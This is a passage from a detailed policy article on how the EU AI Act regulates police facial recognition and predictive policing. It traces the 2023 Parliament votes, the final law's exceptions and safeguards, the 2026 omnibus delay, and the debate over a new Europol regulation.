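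Vitanov also argued that people who want to hide from AI will always find a way, and that innocent people suffer as a result. He cited a Pentagon project in which a system designed to detect humans missed all eight soldiers who tried to get past it. Some somersaulted for 300 metres, others hid in cardboard boxes and one disguised himself as a tree. The example is weak evidence about facial recognition, because the system was trying to detect people, not identify them. Evasion is a problem in searches for terrorists who plan ahead. It matters less in searches for a lost child, although an abductor could cover the child's face or stay away from cameras.

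The objection to the cameras applies however accurate they are. Breyer said that thousands of people are wanted under judges' orders at any given time, so the police would always have someone to look for and could use the exception almost permanently. After the vote, he said that the system has to scan everyone to find even one person. EDRi made a similar argument about missing children and terrorism, and cited the European Data Protection Supervisor's view that police routinely use such cases to justify near-permanent surveillance.

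Rob Rooken, a Dutch member of the conservative ECR, feared that the list of exceptions would grow. He said in his speech that exceptions start with terrorists and lost children, then extend to serious crime and then to other suspects. Opposition to live identification therefore didn't come only from the left and the liberals.

EPP members responded mainly by calling for judicial control. The Polish MEP Krzysztof Hetman wanted to allow live identification only in strictly defined cases and only by decision of an independent court. Pilar del Castillo, from Spain, asked for a judge's authorisation and a time limit. In a written statement, Vandenkendelaere, who had made the EPP's case in 2021, also called for a geographical limit. Zarzalejos objected to opponents' repeated references to China, saying the debate was about specific exceptions under the European rule of law, not about China or Russia.

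This is a fair answer to the charge that the EPP wanted Chinese-style surveillance. A judge can refuse a request, and limits on time and place can stop a search for one child from becoming a search for everyone on the police's list. It is a weaker answer to Breyer's point, because judges would issue the orders that kept the system running, and the cameras would remain in place between searches.

The two sides also differed on how far to trust future governments. Lagodinsky recalled that Russian police, too, had acted under criminal laws when they used facial recognition to pull people out of the metro for political reasons. At the November 2022 event, Hahn had said that some governments inside the EU were already working against democratic principles. The EPP's safeguards could do much of what it wanted if courts remain independent, but if they don't, the equipment will already be in place.

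### The votes of 14 June 2023

The plenary rejected all of the EPP's amendments on live identification the next day, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban*. The counts below come from Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, AMBER Alert Europe, Breyer and Agence Europe.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstentions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on live identification | 335 | 235 | Not given | Adopted |
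| EPP amendment on searches for missing children | 268 | 300 | 48 | Rejected |
| EPP recital on the benefits of live identification | 233 | 327 | Not given | Rejected |
| Ban on automated behaviour monitoring | 277 | 306 | 38 | Rejected |
| AI Act text as a whole | 499 | 28 | 93 | Adopted |

The recital, an explanatory passage without binding force, would have said that benefits to society and to children's safety could in extraordinary circumstances outweigh the risks of live identification. It lost heavily, but the vote on missing children was much closer, and 17 MEPs could have reversed the result by changing sides. Schwab had predicted support from outside the EPP, and at least 69 of the votes for that exception came from there. Andrus Ansip, an Estonian member of Renew, was probably sympathetic. He wrote that he opposed a total ban and would let courts authorise live facial recognition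 for especially serious crimes. At least 35 MEPs who voted for the ban did not vote against the exception for missing children, so Lenaers had chosen his strongest example.

These totals don't show how individual coordinators voted. Lenaers had asked his colleagues to support the exceptions. Neither Sippel nor in 't Veld spoke in the debate, although Sippel's speech the previous November had left little room for any exceptions.

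A proposed ban on behaviour monitoring failed by 29 votes, showing that the majority's support for bans had limits. Unlike facial recognition, these systems don't need to identify anyone. They analyse camera footage for behaviour that the software treats as unusual, and France was planning to use them at the 2024 Paris Olympics. MEPs also declined to go beyond the committee text on recordings. According to EDRi, the plenary adopted word for word what the committees had agreed in May.

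Benifei was pleased with the outcome. "It's better to respect pacts," he said, adding that those who break them lose face. He expected the EPP to be constructive from then on, and pointed out that a very large majority of the group had supported the text as a whole.

The first trilogue began that evening. EDRi reported that the Council wanted wider exceptions and weaker safeguards than the Commission had proposed. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, still favoured allowing live use in specific cases such as terrorism or missing children, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*. Lenaers had lost in the Parliament, but the Council and the Commission were much closer to him than to Sippel on this point.

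## What became law, and what have the coordinators done since?

The Parliament's negotiators did not get the full ban on live facial recognition into law. They reached a deal with the Council on 9 December 2023, according to European Sources Online, and it lets police identify people live for certain purposes. In Amnesty International's *Bloc’s decision to not ban public mass surveillance in AI Act*, Mher Hakobyan, the organisation's AI adviser, accused the Parliament of giving in to pressure from national governments.

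The negotiators did better on the other bans. The Commission had proposed banning only four practices: subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring, and live identification by police. A presentation from the Council of the EU calls that list "deliberately narrow". *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) points out that the final law has more prohibitions. The additions that matter most to the police had all been in the Parliament's text. The last column below follows the adopted regulation, from the Council of the EU.

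| Use | Commission proposal, April 2021 | Parliament's position, June 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification by police in public spaces | Banned, except for missing people, terrorist threats and suspects in serious crimes | Banned without exceptions | Banned, except for similar purposes and only if national law allows it |
| Live identification by others in public spaces | No ban | Banned | No ban, but data protection law applies |
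| Post identification | No ban | Banned, except for serious crimes with a court's prior approval | Allowed for targeted searches, often with approval up to 48 hours later |
| Predictive policing | No ban | Banned | Banned if it scores individuals solely by profiling or personality |
| Untargeted collection of faces for databases | No ban | Banned | Banned |
| Emotion recognition | No ban | Banned for police and border authorities, and in workplaces and schools | Banned in workplaces and education only |
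| Sorting people by sensitive traits | No ban | Banned | Banned for traits such as race and religion, with an exception for law enforcement |

The Parliament's clearest success was on the collection of facial images. Four years after in 't Veld and her colleagues asked about Clearview, the final law prohibited the company's method, with no exception for the police. But the ban covers systems that "create or expand" facial recognition databases, so it's less clear how it applies to a police force that only searches a database somebody else has built.

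The ban on emotion recognition became law without the part that applied to the police. It therefore does not cover a border lie detector like iBorderCtrl, which had alarmed MEPs in 2021.

### When police may identify people live

Article 5 of the Act allows live identification by police in publicly accessible spaces only when it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- Searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people.
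- Preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack.
- Finding or identifying someone suspected of an offence on a list annexed to the Act, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

These are close to the exceptions in the EPP's defeated amendment of June 2023. The law's exception for missing people is wider than the one Lenaers had argued for, since it isn't limited to children. Its exception for criminals is narrower than the one in Didier's version, which had a threshold of three years.

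Even under the exceptions, police can use live identification only if a national law allows it and specifies the purposes and the offences. A government can allow all, some or none of the Act's purposes, and it can set stricter rules. National politicians therefore still have much to debate. Euronews' *KI-Gesetz der EU* (2026) reported a dispute over facial recognition in Italy in July 2026.

For each use, the police also need approval from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. This is weaker than the court approval Hetman insisted on in 2023. Other safeguards, such as limits on the time, the area and the people concerned, resemble the EPP's proposals.

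National authorities must report to the Commission every year on how police use these systems, including the number of decisions on requests for approval and their results. The Commission then publishes combined figures, which should eventually show how often police use the exceptions. But the Act doesn't specifically require figures on how many searches found the person police were looking for, evidence that MEPs lacked when they argued about missing children.

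### A suspect in a railway station

Suppose an informant tells the police that a man they suspect of murder will leave from the city's main station this evening. The police have his photograph and want to compare it with the faces of people passing the station's cameras.

1. They check that national law allows live searches for murder suspects. Murder is on the Act's list, but the country must also have chosen to include it.
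2. The force must have assessed how the system affects fundamental rights and entered it in an EU database. In an urgent case the registration can come slightly later.
3. They ask a judge for approval and explain why they need the search. A request for one man, one station and one evening has a reasonable chance. A request to watch every station for a month would probably go beyond what is strictly necessary.
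4. If the train leaves in twenty minutes, they can start immediately and ask for approval within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results.
5. If the system reports a match, an officer has to look for other grounds before arresting the man, because the police can't take a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output.
6. They notify the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which supervises AI systems.

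The approval covers a search for one man, but the cameras still scan everyone who walks past, so Breyer's objection to the permanent equipment also applies to the final law. The list of offences does, however, rule out live identification in much everyday policing. The police couldn't use it to find a pickpocket, for example, even with a good tip.

### Recordings and Hahn's complaint

If the murder suspect has already left, detectives may want to search the day's recordings to see which train he took. This is post identification, which Article 26 of the Act regulates much more loosely. The offence doesn't have to be serious, and detectives can search first and request approval up to 48 hours later. The approval must come from a court or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review.

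Police don't need approval for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" if they rely on objective facts directly linked to the offence. Searching a police database with a still from a shop's security video would probably qualify. This is one of the most obvious uses of the technology, so the exemption removes a large part of the court control that the Parliament had wanted. A separate EU law of 2024, known as Prüm II, lets national police forces search one another's facial images, so the search may extend to other member states.

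The police still can't run untargeted searches of recordings, with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a specific missing person. They must document each use of the software in the police file, and they can't make a decision with adverse legal effects solely because it found a match.

The December 2023 deal required a court's approval and a strictly defined list of crimes, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’*, which draws on reporting by Politico. The full legal text that the Council drafted by 22 December let police search recordings without a court's approval. Svenja Hahn, Renew's shadow rapporteur, said in January 2024 that this was not what the negotiators had agreed, and warned of uses otherwise known only from authoritarian states such as China.

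The adopted law supports Hahn's description of the result, but it is harder to establish that anyone changed the terms after the deal. The December agreement was political, and Amnesty International noted at the time that intensive technical meetings would follow before the text was final. Drafters had to settle details that the negotiators may have left open, and the exemption for identifying a suspect could have been one of them. But Hahn had been a negotiator herself, so her account of what they had agreed deserves some weight.

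A defender of the text could answer that the police still need approval to track a known suspect and that untargeted searches remain illegal. This is a reasonable reply to the comparison with China, but it doesn't address the complaint about how the wording came about.

The Parliament approved the law on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council approved it on 21 May. These totals don't show how Sippel, in 't Veld and Lenaers voted.

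### What remains of the ban on predictive policing

The final law prohibits software that assesses a person's risk of committing a crime, but only if the software relies solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. Profiling here means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. A program that marks a 19-year-old as a likely burglar because of his age, address and lack of a job would be illegal.

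Police may still use software to help them judge whether someone was involved in a crime, if objective and verifiable facts already link the person to it. For example, detectives with evidence of a fraud could use a program to analyse a suspect's bank transfers.

Programs that predict where crime will occur also seem to fall outside the ban because they don't assess individuals, even if police end up stopping residents of the marked streets more often.

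The word "solely" is likely to cause the most trouble. Suppose the program that marked the 19-year-old also uses an earlier arrest. The police could argue that it no longer relies solely on profiling. A critic could reply that the arrest is just more personal data in the profile. The same program might therefore be legal or illegal depending on what counts as profiling. The Parliament's 2021 resolution avoided this problem because its objection didn't depend on profiling being the only basis.

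### The bans in force and the 2026 delay

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and each case needs its own assessment, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

A 2025 Hungarian law lets police use facial recognition to identify people who attend banned Pride marches. Identifying marchers live would almost certainly break the AI Act. Attending is punishable by a fine, far below the four-year threshold, and a peaceful march doesn't fit the other permitted purposes.

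The answer is less clear if the police film the march and search the footage a few days later. That is post identification, which the Act doesn't ban. Article 26 would forbid an untargeted search with no link to a criminal offence, and attending a march may be too minor to count as one. But Article 26 did not apply in 2025 and still doesn't.

The AI Act's requirements on approval, documentation and reporting for police who search recordings for a face were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, together with most other obligations for high-risk systems of this kind. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Until then, police who run these searches still have to follow data protection law and their national rules. Systems already on the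 market by the new date get a further grace period if their design doesn't change significantly, so some police forces may not have to comply even then.

The delay weakens the Parliament's original bargain. In 2023, Benifei relied on the judge's control over recordings. The final law had already loosened that control, and the omnibus has now delayed it by sixteen months.

The omnibus makes two smaller changes that concern the police:

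- It bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The authorities can still generate abuse material where national law allows it for criminal investigations.
- It lets organisations that use high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. If police forces use this power, they could check whether their software makes more mistakes with some racial groups, as Vitanov had argued in 2023.

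The Parliament approved the omnibus on 16 June 2026.

### The coordinators and the new Europol law

Lenaers stayed active on police legislation after Düpont replaced him as coordinator. In May 2025 he was the Parliament's negotiator on a law to strengthen Europol's work against migrant smuggling. He said the negotiators had secured an extra €50 million and 50 new staff for the agency, according to the EPP Group's *Meer geld, meer personeel, meer macht voor Europol* (2025).

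Four of the current coordinators took part in a plenary debate on internal security in autumn 2025, reported in Agence Europe's *EU internal security*. The debate was more about police access to data, including encrypted messages, than about facial recognition. Sippel and Bricmont argued that more security doesn't automatically require more surveillance of the population. Sippel's argument was consistent with her 2022 speech against facial recognition. Keller wanted to strengthen the EU's agencies and cooperation between national forces, while respecting the rule of law. Kanko concentrated on support for police officers. Agence Europe's report doesn't mention Düpont, Leggeri, Strik or Galán Pérez, and the EPP member it quotes is Tomas Tobé, a Swedish vice-chair of the group.

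Europol is now the main test of these positions. In April, Renew Europe (2026) called for the agency to make better use of technology, including AI, against cross-border crime. Sophie Wilmès and Raquel García Hermida-van der Walle, rather than Keller, presented the paper. García Hermida-van der Walle belongs to D66, in 't Veld's former party.

Magnus Brunner, the commissioner for internal affairs, had similar ambitions. He told LIBE that he wanted to make information sharing the "default option", win a "technological arms race" and double Europol's budget, according to Agence Europe's *Magnus Brunner unveils four strategic priorities for Europol’s next mandate*. Tobé again replied for the EPP and agreed that Europe needed a strong response.

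The Commission proposed the new Europol regulation on 24 June 2026. Romain Lanneau argues against it in Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026). Europol can currently store only limited data, in categories such as victim or suspect, and only if it is related to existing investigations. Lanneau says the proposal would let Europol go "fishing for data" on people with no link to an investigation and decide afterwards whether it is relevant. The proposal would also let Europol take part in research projects funded by Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund, which the 2022 law bars it from bidding for.

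The Commission argues that automatic processing would speed up the exchange of intelligence and free national officers from administrative work. This is plausible, since sorting large files by hand is slow. But the manual step also helps keep irrelevant people out of the system. If software filtered them out later, Europol would already hold their data. Much the same problem led the European Data Protection Supervisor to order deletions in 2022.

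Former officials have also cast doubt on whether Europol follows its existing rules. In May 2026 they told journalists that it had for years run "shadow systems" outside its main network, where data protection requirements did not apply in practice. If they are right, new safeguards would not be enough without closer inspection.

On the day of the proposal, Düpont called for a stronger Europol, with more powers in cross-border investigations, a wider mandate, better information exchange and more staff (EPP Group, *Europol versterken om georganiseerde misdaad en terrorisme aan te pakken*, 2026). Her quoted remarks don't mention AI.

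Kanko was more specific about technology, saying in ECR Group's *Kanko* that Europol must be able to analyse large amounts of data, help national forces in real time and serve as a European hub for new technological tools. She also promised to "put the brakes on" any transfer of national policing powers to the agency. Unlike Sippel and Bricmont, whose reservation is about how closely the police watch people, she is concerned with who controls the police. A text that left national governments in charge could therefore satisfy her and still allow the data collection that Lanneau objects to.

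The Parliament will decide on the regulation on an equal footing with the Council, according to European Parliament's *New Europol Regulation* (2026).
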